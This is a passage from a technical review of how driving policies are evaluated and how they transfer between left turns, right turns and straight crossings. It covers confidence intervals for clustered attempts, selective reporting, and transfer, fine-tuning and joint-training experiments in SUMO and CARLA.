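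These formulas assume that attempts are independent. Two left turns at the same junction have the same kerb, sight lines and lane markings, so if the policy cuts the corner once, it will probably do so again. In some simulators the second attempt is an exact copy of the first, so it adds no information.

A standard correction estimates how many independent attempts the data are worth. With $k$ attempts at each junction and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes at the same junction, $n$ attempts are worth about

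$$\frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 200 left turns in the example took place at ten junctions, with 20 attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes at the same junction. They then give about as much information as 19 independent attempts, and the interval widens from 74–85 percent to about 58–92 percent.

The HUGSIM part of LaWanle has this problem. Its 99 turns lie at only 22 places, because many scenarios reuse the same road and change only the traffic. Gao and colleagues start each turn from eight slightly different positions, which produces nearly 700 scored attempts per model but no new junctions. Success depends heavily on the place. At five of the 22 places, the policy they trained passes fewer than one start in ten, while some other model passes at least four in five.

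They estimate the uncertainty in each pass rate with a bootstrap over scenes, the recorded stretches of road that the simulator reconstructs. Each draw takes 21 scenes at random from the 21 available, allowing repeats, and keeps all the turns and starts of each scene together. They calculate the pass rate for each of 10,000 draws and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. For WA-JEPA's 68 percent, that range is 51 to 83 percent. It would have been about 65 to 72 percent if all the starts had been independent. The range for garage, 34 to 67 percent, overlaps with WA-JEPA's, so the difference between the two models is much less certain than the number of attempts suggests.

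Gao and colleagues could distinguish between the models in only four of the 21 pairs that seven models form. Even those four results need some caution, because 21 comparisons at this confidence level would produce about one apparent difference by chance if all the models were equally good.

Resampling whole groups is the standard remedy, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this by treating repeated answers to one question as a group. The method works less well with few groups, and 21 scenes are not many. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, warns that such estimates can be unreliable when there are few runs. To support a claim about unfamiliar junctions, researchers need to test more junctions, because more starts at the same ones would barely help. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the equivalent point about robot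 hands, where support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, however often the hand grasps each one.

### Turns the car never reaches

Some attempts end before the manoeuvre begins. Odyssey, another of LaWanle's sources, has routes with several turns each, and the simulator stops the drive if the car leaves its route, so one bad turn can keep a model from attempting the later ones. The share of turns never reached was between 16 and 40 percent for the six released models and 1 percent for the policy that Gao and colleagues trained.

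They count turns that a model never reached as failures, and by that count their own policy ranks first, with a 56 percent success rate. On the 46 turns that every model reached, it passes 47 percent and ranks fifth, while garage ranks first with 57 percent. None of the four models above it leads by a statistically significant margin, so these results do not show that it is worse at turning. But it ranks first in the full count mostly because it reached junctions that the other models did not.

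Counting missed turns as failures measures how well a model completes the turns on a route. Comparing only shared turns comes closer to measuring how well it turns, but leaves fewer cases and tends to drop turns that come after difficult junctions. If each model is judged on all the turns it reached, their policy is first again, with a success rate of 57 percent against 48 percent for garage. However, that comparison uses different turns for each model, and a model that drops out early avoids the harder turns later in the route.

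### What a report should contain

Gao and colleagues recommend that closed-loop studies report success per manoeuvre alongside the benchmark score. At a minimum, a report should give the number of attempts and successes for each manoeuvre, the success rate with its confidence interval, the kinds of failure, the number of attempts that never reached the junction, and the result of a simple baseline. It should also state how many different junctions the attempts cover, because the confidence interval depends on that number.

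Percentages without counts can mislead. In another of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' experiments, one robot policy served a pancake successfully in 15 of 18 trials (83 percent) and a second did so in 11 of 17 (65 percent). They calculated an 11 percent chance that the second policy was actually better. Ten times as many trials with the same percentages would leave hardly any doubt. They also recommend writing down exactly what counts as success before the test. Three of them had watched the same robot pour ice into a sink and disagreed about whether it had succeeded.

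The kinds of failure matter because similar success rates can come from different weaknesses. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 trials respectively. The first usually failed by not grasping the bar or by dropping it. The second picked it up every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. In driving, the *Lao Siji* policy was at fault in 10 front collisions in left turns over three training runs, 9 of them with crossing or oncoming traffic. In right turns it was at fault in 12, 7 of them with stationary vehicles. Better judgement of gaps would address the left-turn collisions but do little to prevent those with stationary vehicles.

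A baseline, such as a policy that acts at random, shows how much of a score requires skill. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 robot scenarios registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would therefore have scored 2.5 percent. *Driving on Memory* reports that a model without cameras scored 32.2 percent on one part of HUGSIM, while its camera-based counterpart scored 36.4 percent. Each manoeuvre also needs its own baseline figure, because a car that only holds its lane could complete many straight crossings but would never turn left.

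Splitting results too finely leaves few cases in each group, which makes the success rates less certain. If engineers divide the 200 left turns by type of signal and by light or heavy traffic, each of the four groups has about 50 turns, and a success rate of 80 percent then has a confidence interval of 67 to 89 percent. More simulation can narrow these intervals, but it takes a lot of computing time. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) used about 220 hours on one graphics processor to test seven driving agents, and the intervals of agents ranked next to each other still often overlapped.

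Splitting the results also makes selective reporting easier. Dividing all three manoeuvres in the same way gives 12 groups. If two policies are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one group shows a "significant" difference at the 5 percent level is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46 percent. A developer could then publish only the group in which the new policy performs better.

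Even separate success rates for each manoeuvre can mislead. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) warn against the uncritical use of results for separate groups of people, because the groups may differ in ways that affect performance. Similarly, if the left turns in a test are at busier junctions than the right turns, a lower success rate for left turns may reflect the traffic. Testing all three manoeuvres at the same junctions and in the same traffic makes the comparison fairer.

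The main remedy for selective reporting is to choose the groups before the test. The three manoeuvres are a natural choice, since the navigation command already labels every attempt. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) ask evaluators to decide whether a study is meant to confirm a specific difference or to explore. Researchers can look for other patterns afterwards, but they should present them as leads for a new test. When they compare many groups, they should also correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* applies such corrections across every comparison, including those a developer might prefer to leave out. One such correction, Holm's method, would require the strongest of 12 results to reach a significance level of 0.05/12, or about 0.4 percent.

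## Transfer experiments: policies moved to a manoeuvre or junction they were not trained on

Separate success rates show which manoeuvre a policy is bad at. To find out whether skill in one manoeuvre carries over to another, researchers train a policy on one task, move it to a second and count the failures. They mostly do this in simulators, where crashes do no harm.

### Five policies on five tasks

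In an early transfer experiment in 2017, Isele and colleagues tested their wait-or-go policy in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. They trained it by Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The policy could go, or wait for 1, 2, 4 or 8 time steps of 0.2 seconds. The penalty for a collision was ten times the reward for a success. The network's input was a bird's-eye grid of 18 by 26 cells, with the heading and speed of the car in each occupied cell.

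They set up five tasks at junctions without signals, each starting from a standstill. Right is a right turn, Left is a left turn, and Forward is a straight crossing. Left2 is a left turn across two lanes, and Challenge is a straight crossing of six lanes in denser traffic. They trained one policy per task on 25,000 simulated attempts, then ran every policy on every task with no further training. Their statistics come from 10,000 trials of each task. A trial succeeds if the car reaches the goal within 20 seconds without a collision. The table gives the success rates in percent, with each policy's average and lowest rate in the last two columns.

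| Trained on | Tested on Right | Tested on Left | Tested on Left2 | Tested on Forward | Tested on Challenge | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 99.0 | 87.7 | 70.1 | 87.2 | 58.7 | 80.5 | 58.7 |
| Left | 98.5 | 96.3 | 76.3 | 97.2 | 60.7 | 85.8 | 60.7 |
| Left2 | 81.1 | 76.8 | 91.7 | 79.0 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 72.3 |
| Forward | 98.1 | 95.1 | 74.5 | 97.6 | 62.4 | 85.5 | 62.4 |
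| Challenge | 74.1 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 69.9 | 78.5 | 72.7 | 66.2 |

The policy trained for each task did best on that task, and no policy did well on all of them. Averages again hide the weak results, because the policies trained on Right and Left2 average 80.5 and 80.2 percent but have lowest rates of 58.7 and 72.3 percent.

Policies transferred better from left turns to right turns than from right to left. The right-turn policy completed 87.7 percent of left turns, while the left-turn policy completed 98.5 percent of right turns, half a percentage point less than the policy trained on them. Isele, Cosgun and Fujimura (2017) suggest a reason in a companion paper, *Analyzing Knowledge Transfer in Deep Q-Networks for Autonomously Handling Multiple Intersections*. A car turning right can ignore one lane of traffic that matters in all the other tasks, so a policy can learn right turns without taking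 that lane into account. The straight-crossing policy, which had to account for it, completed 95.1 percent of left turns.

Training on a hard task did not reliably prepare a policy for easier ones. The Left2 policy completed only 81.1 percent of ordinary right turns, and the Challenge policy 74.1 percent. The number of lanes mattered more than the manoeuvre. Policies trained on single-lane tasks scored at least 87 percent on each other's tasks, but at most 76 percent on Left2 and 62 percent on Challenge. Isele and colleagues attribute this largely to how the input represents the scene. Extra lanes place cars in grid cells that were rarely or never occupied in single-lane training.

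Almost all the failures were collisions. The companion paper reports the same success rates and lists collisions separately, and time-outs were at most about 0.2 percent of trials. So the policies did not become cautious and wait when the task was unfamiliar. The Challenge policy's successful right turns took 4.02 seconds on average, against 4.70 for the right-turn policy, so it probably set off sooner.

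These experiments test only timing, since the simulator supplied the path. Right, Left and Forward differ in little besides the manoeuvre. Left2 also differs in the number of lanes, and Challenge differs in the number of lanes and the traffic.

The policies were also far from fully trained. With ten times as much training, the same kind of policy completed 99.99 percent of left turns, compared with 96.3 percent here. Isele and colleagues kept training short to prevent over-fitting, so a fully trained specialist might transfer worse than those in the table. The settings are also uncertain, because the companion paper gives the collision penalty as −1 instead of −10 and describes the same traffic density for all five tasks. The smaller penalty would have given a policy much less incentive to wait for a safe gap.

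Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test in *Driving Tasks Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making of Autonomous Vehicles*, using one four-way junction with 15 other vehicles. Once a second, the policy chose whether to accelerate, brake or hold speed, while a conventional controller steered. They tested a policy trained on left turns and another trained on straight crossings on all three manoeuvres. Both policies earned high rewards on right turns, which agrees with the single-lane results from 2017. But each earned less on the other's training manoeuvre than on its own, whereas in the 2017 table, moving a policy between those two tasks barely lowers its performance.

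The later study is too small to settle the disagreement. It used ten test episodes, so a single crash changes a success rate by ten percentage points. It also counted any episode without a collision as a success, which would include an episode in which the car never crossed.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Direct transfer is a severe test, since an engineer would normally let the policy practise the new task. In the companion paper, Isele and colleagues trained a network on one task for 10,000 iterations and fine-tuned it on another for 25,000. In every pair they tested, the network started the second task with a higher success rate than one with random initial weights, and in several pairs it also finished with a higher rate. This shows that the earlier practice was useful, but not that practising another manoeuvre helps as much as extra practice on the same one, because the fine-tuned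 network had already trained for 10,000 iterations.

They then put the fine-tuned network back on its first task. Let $s_A(A \to B)$ be the success rate on task $A$ of a network trained on $A$ and then on $B$, and $s_A(B)$ the success rate on $A$ of a network trained only on $B$. They define empirical retention as

$$s_A(A \to B) - s_A(B)$$

Subtracting the second term, $s_A(B)$, removes any skill at $A$ that a network would gain from practising $B$ alone. Success at $A$, the first task, fell after fine-tuning but usually stayed above $s_A(B)$, so the networks had kept part of what they first learned.

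The networks retained the most performance on their first task when the second had little in common with it, as with a right turn and a multi-lane crossing. Isele and colleagues suggest that such tasks use different parts of the input grid, so training on one leaves the weights for the other mostly unchanged. If so, the pairs of tasks with the least transfer between them may also show the least forgetting.

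Forgetting was more serious when one network learned all five tasks in sequence. Training began with Forward, which at first helped every other task. After about 5,000 attempts, success on right turns started to fall. When training moved to Challenge, Left2 improved and the three single-lane tasks got worse. Training on Right did much more damage to the multi-lane tasks than training on Left or Forward did. Isele and colleagues chose this order to demonstrate forgetting, so other orders might do less harm. Training on all the tasks together would avoid the problem of order.

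Isele and Cosgun (2017) tested transfer from simulation to a real junction in *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*. They recorded traffic from a test car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, while an observer in the car noted when a left turn would be safe. During training, each decision to wait moved the recording forward. A decision to go ended the attempt, which was counted as a success or a collision based on the observer's label.

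The training recording lasted about a minute and captured some 20 passing cars. A network pre-trained in simulation exceeded 90 percent success on it in about half as many iterations as one trained only on the recording. On a second recording from the same junction, success levelled off at 80 percent. When Isele and Cosgun returned the network fine-tuned on real data to a simulated left turn, it repeatedly waited until time ran out. They suspect that it had over-fitted the small amount of data. Both tasks were left turns, so changing the data source was enough to make the policy fail.

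### A world model moved from right turns to left turns

Wang and colleagues studied the move from right to left turns with AdaWM, which learns a policy together with a world model. Given the current state and an action, the world model predicts the next state and the reward, and the policy trains on these predicted drives. For a state $x_t$, it tries to maximise

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r_t + \gamma^2 r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^K r_{t+K-1} + \gamma^K Q(x_{t+K}, a_{t+K})\right]$$

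Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $Q$ estimates all the rewards after the first $K$ predicted steps, given the state $x_{t+K}$ and the action $a_{t+K}$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

On a left turn, the world model may predict the other cars badly, because they now approach from different directions relative to the ego vehicle's path. The policy may also choose the wrong action even when the predictions are right. If $\eta$ is the performance on the old task and $\hat\eta$ the performance on the new one before any fine-tuning, the two-part bound that Wang and colleagues prove is

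$$\eta - \hat\eta \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\gamma^K \mathcal{E}_{\max} + 2\gamma\,\Gamma\,\mathcal{E}_P}{1-\gamma^K}}_{\text{model mismatch}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Gamma\left(\frac{4 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma^K}\right)\mathcal{E}_\pi}_{\text{policy mismatch}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal{E}_P$ limits the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state in the new task
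- $\mathcal{E}_{\max}$ limits the error in the predicted states themselves
- $\mathcal{E}_\pi$ is the largest distance between the action probabilities of the old policy and those of the best policy for the new task
- $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward
- $\Gamma$ is a constant that grows with how sharply the reward changes between similar states and actions

The distance between probability distributions is total variation, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The proof assumes that the reward and the policy change smoothly from one state to the next.

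The rule for fine-tuning follows from asking which half of the bound is larger. Rearranging the terms gives the condition for updating the world model:

$$\mathcal{E}_P \ge C_1 \mathcal{E}_\pi - C_2, \quad C_1 = \frac{2 r_{\max}(1-\gamma^K)}{\gamma(1-\gamma)} + 2, \quad C_2 = \frac{\gamma^{K-1}\mathcal{E}_{\max}}{2\Gamma}$$

Otherwise, the system updates the policy. In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the two constants with one number $C$ and update the model whenever its measured mismatch is more than $C$ times the policy's. With $C = 5$, if the model mismatch were 0.30 and the policy mismatch 0.05, the system would update the model, because 0.30 is more than $5 \times 0.05 = 0.25$. If the policy mismatch were 0.08, the threshold would be 0.40 and the system would update the policy.

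The practical rule is only loosely connected to the theorem. The bound uses the distance to the best policy for the new task, which nobody knows in advance, but the published algorithm measures how far the current policy has moved from the pretrained one. That distance is zero at the start of fine-tuning, however unsuitable the policy is for a left turn. Elsewhere, the paper describes comparing the states visited in the two tasks, which isn't the quantity in the bound either.

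### What fine-tuning recovered

Wang and colleagues tested AdaWM in CARLA, an open-source 3D driving simulator. The policy receives a bird's-eye map built from the simulator's own data and chooses one of three accelerations and one of five steering angles while following given waypoints. Unlike the policies in SUMO, it can fail at steering as well as timing. A trial succeeds if the car reaches the goal without a collision, but the results do not separate steering failures from timing failures.

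They pretrained the system for 12 hours on a right turn in moderate traffic, where it reached a 68 percent success rate. They then fine-tuned it for one hour on each new task and compared AdaWM's rule with three simpler strategies: updating only the policy, updating only the world model, and alternating between them. The table gives success rates in percent.

| New task | No fine-tuning | Policy only | Model only | Alternating | AdaWM |
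|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, moderate traffic, same town | 28 | 61 | 68 | 60 | 72 |
| Left turn, dense traffic, same town | 35 | 61 | 63 | 58 | 70 |
| Right turn, dense traffic, another town | 32 | 63 | 48 | 50 | 66 |
| Roundabout, moderate traffic, same town | 40 | 72 | 60 | 52 | 82 |

Without fine-tuning, the success rate fell from 68 percent on the original right turn to 28 and 35 percent on the two left turns. It also fell to 32 percent on a right turn in another town with denser traffic, so a policy can fail just as badly at the manoeuvre it was trained on. An hour of fine-tuning raised success on the left turns to 72 and 70 percent, slightly above the original rate.

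Practice of any kind produced most of that gain, since even the weakest strategy reached 60 and 58 percent on the left turns. Updating only the model worked better than updating only the policy on both left turns, though by just two points in dense traffic. Updating only the policy was clearly better on the right turn in another town and at the roundabout. This fits the explanation that moving from right to left mainly disrupts predictions about other cars. Updating the wrong part can also reduce success. In a further test involving a turning vehicle and a pedestrian, updating only the model lowered success from 58 to 44 percent, while updating only the policy raised it to 76 percent.

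The evidence that AdaWM's rule beats the simpler strategies on left turns is weaker. The rule leads the best of them by 4 and 7 points on the two left turns, and the results have no confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues say that with a very large $C$, the rule effectively updates only the policy. Yet with $C = 100$, success on the two turns was 43 and 32 percent, compared with 61 percent on both for the policy-only strategy. If two nearly equivalent methods can differ by 18 and 29 points, a lead of 4 to 7 points may be due to chance.

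Comparisons with other developers' systems provide even less evidence about the rule. VAD and UniAD, two driving models trained on recorded drives, succeeded on 10 and 4 percent of the left turns. Wang and colleagues ran both without fine-tuning because the models were designed for training on fixed data. AdaWM had trained on each task for an hour, so its advantage could come entirely from that training.

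The drop from 68 to 28 percent also cannot be attributed to the left turn alone. Each task is a single route, and the left-turn route in moderate traffic differs from the training route in location and weather as well as manoeuvre. The weather probably matters little, since the policy's map does not come from cameras, but the location could matter a great deal. The junctions for the dense left turn and the right turn in the other town also lack signals, which the training junction had. Testing the policy on a second right-turn route in the same town, with signals and moderate traffic, would have shown how much of the 40-point drop came from the new location alone.

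The fine-tuned rates are also narrower in meaning, since they measure how well the system learned one particular left turn, not whether it could handle others. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the system could still turn right after fine-tuning, which is an important question given the forgetting found in 2017.

### New layouts and slower traffic

If a policy fails because cars appear in unfamiliar parts of its input, changing the input might help. Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation*. They divide the 50 metres of path ahead of the ego vehicle into one-metre patches. At the patch where another car's path first crosses the ego vehicle's, the input gives the time until that car arrives, until it has passed, until the next car arrives, and until the ego vehicle arrives.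 The input leaves out the shape of the road, so a left turn and a straight crossing give the policy the same input if the other cars reach the ego vehicle's path at the same distances and times.

Kurzer and colleagues trained one policy on straight crossings with a single lane in each direction, and another on straight crossings with three lanes in each direction. The policies controlled only speed, starting 100 metres before the junction. They were tested on thirteen scenarios, with 1,000 attempts at each. An attempt failed after a collision, a near-collision or 100 seconds without getting through. The other cars never braked for the ego vehicle, so some of the collisions would not happen in real traffic. For comparison, Kurzer and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule that accelerates if every other car will reach the crossing point at least 1.6 seconds before or after the ego vehicle,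 and brakes otherwise. The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the scenarios and the average over all thirteen.

| Scenario | Trained on one lane | Trained on three lanes | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight crossing, one lane each way | 87.4 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Left turn, one lane each way | 90.3 | 89.8 | 98.5 |
| Merging into traffic | 92.7 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Straight crossing, three lanes each way | 58.0 | 83.9 | 73.0 |
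| Three lanes each way, then a second junction | 52.8 | 64.8 | 85.7 |
| Following a car | 99.2 | 91.3 | 100.0 |
| Following a slower car | 39.3 | 97.2 | 88.5 |
| Average of all thirteen | 76.3 | 84.2 | 87.7 |

Both policies did better on left turns, which they had not trained on, than on the crossings they had trained on. Changing the number of lanes hurt performance far more than changing the manoeuvre. The one-lane policy's success rate dropped to 58.0 percent on the three-lane crossing, although the manoeuvre was the same. The policy did worst behind a slower car, a scenario with no junction, where its success rate was 39.3 percent and every failure was a collision or near-collision.

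These results show that a policy that learned to judge gaps on straight crossings can also judge them on left turns when it is given the path. It is unclear how much the special input contributed, because Kurzer and colleagues did not train a policy with an ordinary grid on the same scenarios. They also had no policy trained on left turns, so the size of any transfer loss is unknown.

Neither policy matched the hand-written rule on average. A third policy, trained on both kinds of straight crossing, averaged 85.8 percent, still below the rule. It also had more collisions and near-collisions than the three-lane policy (14.2 percent against 9.6 percent), because the three-lane policy more often failed by waiting.

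### Held-out junctions and heavier traffic

In other experiments, researchers train a policy at several junctions and test it at different ones. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained policies at seven unsignalised junctions in one CARLA town and tested them at three others, a T-junction and two four-way junctions. Their policy receives a camera image, a laser scan and a navigation command. It picks a target speed and a sideways offset from the lane centre, and a conventional planner turns these into a path.

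The experiments varied the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum the scenario allows. These results come from the best of the three reward designs, which penalises risky closeness to other vehicles as well as collisions.

| Traffic density | Success | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

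Doubling the density roughly doubled the collision rate. The car also left the road more often, even though the roads had not changed. Without the risk penalty, the car almost never left the road, but it collided in 35.5 percent of attempts at the lowest density and 62.7 percent at the highest. Abouelazm and colleagues see a trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. Timing and steering failures are therefore not always independent, since a policy may leave the road to avoid another car.

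A follow-up by Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, leaves steering to a conventional controller, so the policy controls only acceleration and braking. During training, the policy could follow a rule-based driver whenever its estimates were uncertain. At three held-out junctions, its success rate was 73.5 percent at a traffic density of 0.75 and 60.7 percent at 1.0. Without the advice, the rates were 67.0 and 55.3 percent. The denser traffic lowered success by about 12 percentage points, while the advice raised it by about 6.

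These rates are averages over three training runs, each tested three times, with standard deviations of roughly 3 to 7 points. Success at a density of 0.75 rose to 76 percent with an added rule that the car brake to a stop whenever the predicted outcomes of its chosen action varied unusually widely.

At the same densities, the 2026 policy's success rate was 12 to 13 points higher than the 2025 policy's. The learning algorithm and the input changed along with the steering task, so the simpler steering may not explain the difference. The 2025 study also counted both vehicles and obstacles when measuring density, while the 2026 study counted only vehicles.

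Neither study reports success rates at the training junctions, so the drop caused by unfamiliar layouts is unknown. A policy that succeeds in 73 percent of attempts at a new junction might have done no better at the old ones. The density results have a similar weakness, because heavier traffic is harder for any driver and a policy trained only in heavy traffic might show much the same decline.

A policy's training score is a useful baseline for its transfer score only if the two tests are equally hard. In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in one CARLA town, in heavy rain and fog at night, and reached 91.2 percent success there. The policy reached 100 percent in a second town without further training. Moving to a new town does not make a policy better, so the second test was probably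 easier or too short to reveal failures. In a third town, success was 85.0 percent even after the policy had adapted to it. The results for the first town list no collisions, road departures or time-outs per kilometre, which leaves the 8.8 percent of failed attempts unexplained.

None of the three studies separates its results by manoeuvre. A drop in success rate at new junctions could therefore come from left turns alone, or from test routes that include more of them. Separate success rates for left turns, right turns and straight crossings, at both the training junctions and the new ones, would show whether an unfamiliar junction reduces success on left turns more than on the other two manoeuvres.

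## Joint training: one policy taught all three manoeuvres

Joint training mixes all three manoeuvres from the start, which avoids the forgetting that occurs when a policy learns them in sequence. In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained a joint policy for a junction without signals and compared it with separate policies for each manoeuvre.

### How the joint policy works

The policy sets a target speed between 0 and 9 metres per second, and the simulator steers the car along the correct path. The input is a list of 33 numbers. Four describe the ego vehicle's speed and lane, and 25 describe the speed, position and heading of the five nearest cars. The input leaves out cars more than 75 metres away or more than 5 metres behind. The last four numbers are a task code $g$, which tells the policy which manoeuvre to perform:

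- left turn: $g = [1, 0, 0, 1]$
- straight crossing: $g = [0, 1, 0, 1]$
- right turn: $g = [0, 0, 1, 1]$

The final 1 stands for a goal that all three share, which is to get through quickly.

The reward has four matching parts. On a left turn, the left-turn part is +30 for reaching the goal and −650 for a collision, while the straight and right-turn parts stay at zero. The shared part is −0.15 per time step, −0.3 per step once half the time has gone, and −50 if time runs out. Ignoring the per-step penalties, setting off is better than waiting for the time limit only if the chance of a collision is below about 12 percent.

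During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward an action will lead to in the current state $s$. It has one output for each part of the reward, and the task code selects the relevant ones:

$$Q(s, a, g) = g^\top \mathrm{Critic}(s, a, g)$$

For a left turn, $Q$ is the sum of the left-turn and shared outputs. A crash on a left turn therefore doesn't directly lower the critic's right-turn output. Liu and colleagues wanted to keep the policy from favouring one manoeuvre.

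The policy network uses attention to decide which cars matter. It computes a query vector $q$ from the ego vehicle's state, and a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ for each vehicle $i$, including the ego vehicle. Vehicle $i$ then gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The network bases its decision on the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i v_i$, so a car on a conflicting path can count for more than one driving away.

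### How the safety layer corrects an action

The safety layer described earlier corrects any action that would push a danger signal past its limit. The signal is

$$c(s) = \mu t_0 - \eta\,\mathrm{TTC}(s)$$

where TTC is the estimated time to collision with the nearest car, $t_0$ is the length of a time step (0.1 seconds), and $\mu$ and $\eta$ are constants. A value above zero counts as unsafe. Liu and colleagues let a random policy drive for 4 million steps and trained a network $f(s)$ on the results to predict how an action changes the signal:

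$$c(s') \approx c(s) + f(s)^\top a$$

If the policy proposes action $a_0$, the layer replaces it with

$$a^* = a_0 - \left[\frac{f(s)^\top a_0 + c(s)}{f(s)^\top f(s)}\right]^+ f(s)$$

where $[x]^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. For example, treat the action as a single number and suppose that $c = -0.2$, $f = 0.5$ and $a_0 = 0.8$. The predicted signal is $-0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.2$, which is unsafe. The bracket equals $0.2/0.25 = 0.8$, so the corrected action is $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and the predicted signal falls to exactly zero.

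### Joint and separate policies compared

Liu and colleagues tested the policies in the SUMO traffic simulator over 1,000 episodes. They compared them with an earlier method based on Q-learning, a rule-based car-following model and a policy that acts at random.

| Policy | Left turns completed | Right turns completed | Average time, left | Average time, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 97.1% | 99.5% | 9.40 s | 6.62 s |
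| Separate | 98.3% | 99.4% | 10.35 s | 5.35 s |
| Earlier method, joint | 96.9% | 96.3% | 12.37 s | 7.47 s |
| Earlier method, separate | 95.5% | 96.9% | 14.29 s | 8.09 s |
| Car-following rule | 73.4% | 97.3% | 5.51 s | 9.68 s |
| Random | 52.4% | 91.2% | 15.96 s | 12.46 s |

The joint policy did slightly worse than the separate policy on left turns and about the same on right turns. If each figure comes from 1,000 attempts, the joint policy failed 29 left turns and the separate policy failed 17, a difference that could be due to chance. With the earlier method, joint training improved results on left turns and slightly worsened them on right turns.

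A high score on right turns is weak evidence of skill, because the random policy completed 91.2 percent of them. The joint policy completed 99.5 percent, only 8.3 points more, whereas on left turns it beat the random policy by 44.7 points. A fairer comparison is the share of the random policy's failures that the joint policy avoids, which is 94 percent for both manoeuvres. By this measure, the joint policy is as skilled at left turns as at right turns.

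The table has no results for straight crossings. Liu and colleagues explain that other cars usually yielded to the ego vehicle when it went straight or turned right, which made those tasks too easy to show clear differences between methods. The results therefore cannot show whether joint training worsened performance on straight crossings.

They also removed the attention mechanism and the safety layer in turn, but tested the effect only on left turns.

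| Version | Separate policy | Joint policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Attention only | 94.5% | 91.2% |
| Safety layer only | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Both | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Attention, with the safety layer added after training | 94.9% | 91.7% |

The joint policy scores lower than separate training in every row, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Together with the main comparison, this makes it more believable that joint training slightly worsens performance on left turns. The two components together raised success by about 6 points with both joint and separate training, so they mattered more than whether training was joint or separate.

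The safety layer seems to help mainly by changing what the policy learns. Adding it to a finished policy raised success by only about half a percentage point, while training with it from the start raised the joint policy's success rate from 91.2 to 97.1 percent. The layer's settings may explain the difference. With $\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the danger signal reaches zero when a collision is about 0.12 seconds away. A car at 9 metres per second travels about a metre in that time, so it is too late to brake. Errors in the layer's predictions may make it intervene earlier, but it is a poor final safeguard.

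### Results in a more realistic simulator

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in CARLA, which models vehicle motion in more detail. During training, they gradually increased the share of cars that ignored the ego vehicle, and in the test every car ignored it. The complete system succeeded in 89.6 percent of attempts with a separate policy and 91.2 percent with a joint one.

This does not show that joint training is better, because the separate policy's figure appears to cover only left turns, while the joint policy's covers a mixture of manoeuvres. A random policy scored 37.5 percent on the separate policy's test and 63.1 percent on the joint policy's, so the joint policy had the easier test. If the three manoeuvres were equally common in the mixture, the joint policy could have scored 91.2 percent overall while succeeding on as few as 73.6 percent of left turns, with no failures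 on the other two manoeuvres.

The components also helped less in CARLA. The safety layer alone raised success by about half a percentage point in both tests. Attention alone lowered left-turn success from 88.6 to 81.8 percent and almost didn't change success on the mixture.

### Choosing what to practise

A joint policy can practise some manoeuvres more often than others. Before each training episode, Peng and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to choose the number of other cars, from zero to three, and then the manoeuvre. The algorithm favours options that have proved useful before but keeps trying the others. An episode counts as useful if the policy earns a large reward or fails badly, because a bad failure shows that the policy needs more practice. The algorithm makes a fifth of its choices at random, so no manoeuvre disappears from training.

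Of about 5,000 training episodes, 58 percent were left turns, 30 percent straight crossings and 12 percent right turns. Peng and colleagues compared this way of choosing episodes with four others. The table gives success rates from 100 tests of each manoeuvre in CARLA with three other cars.

| How training episodes were chosen | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always three other cars | 36% | 48% | 96% |
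| At random | 44% | 62% | 84% |
| By a schedule set by hand | 54% | 66% | 97% |
| Automatically, by number of cars | 69% | 73% | 98% |
| Automatically, by number of cars and manoeuvre | 80% | 84% | 100% |

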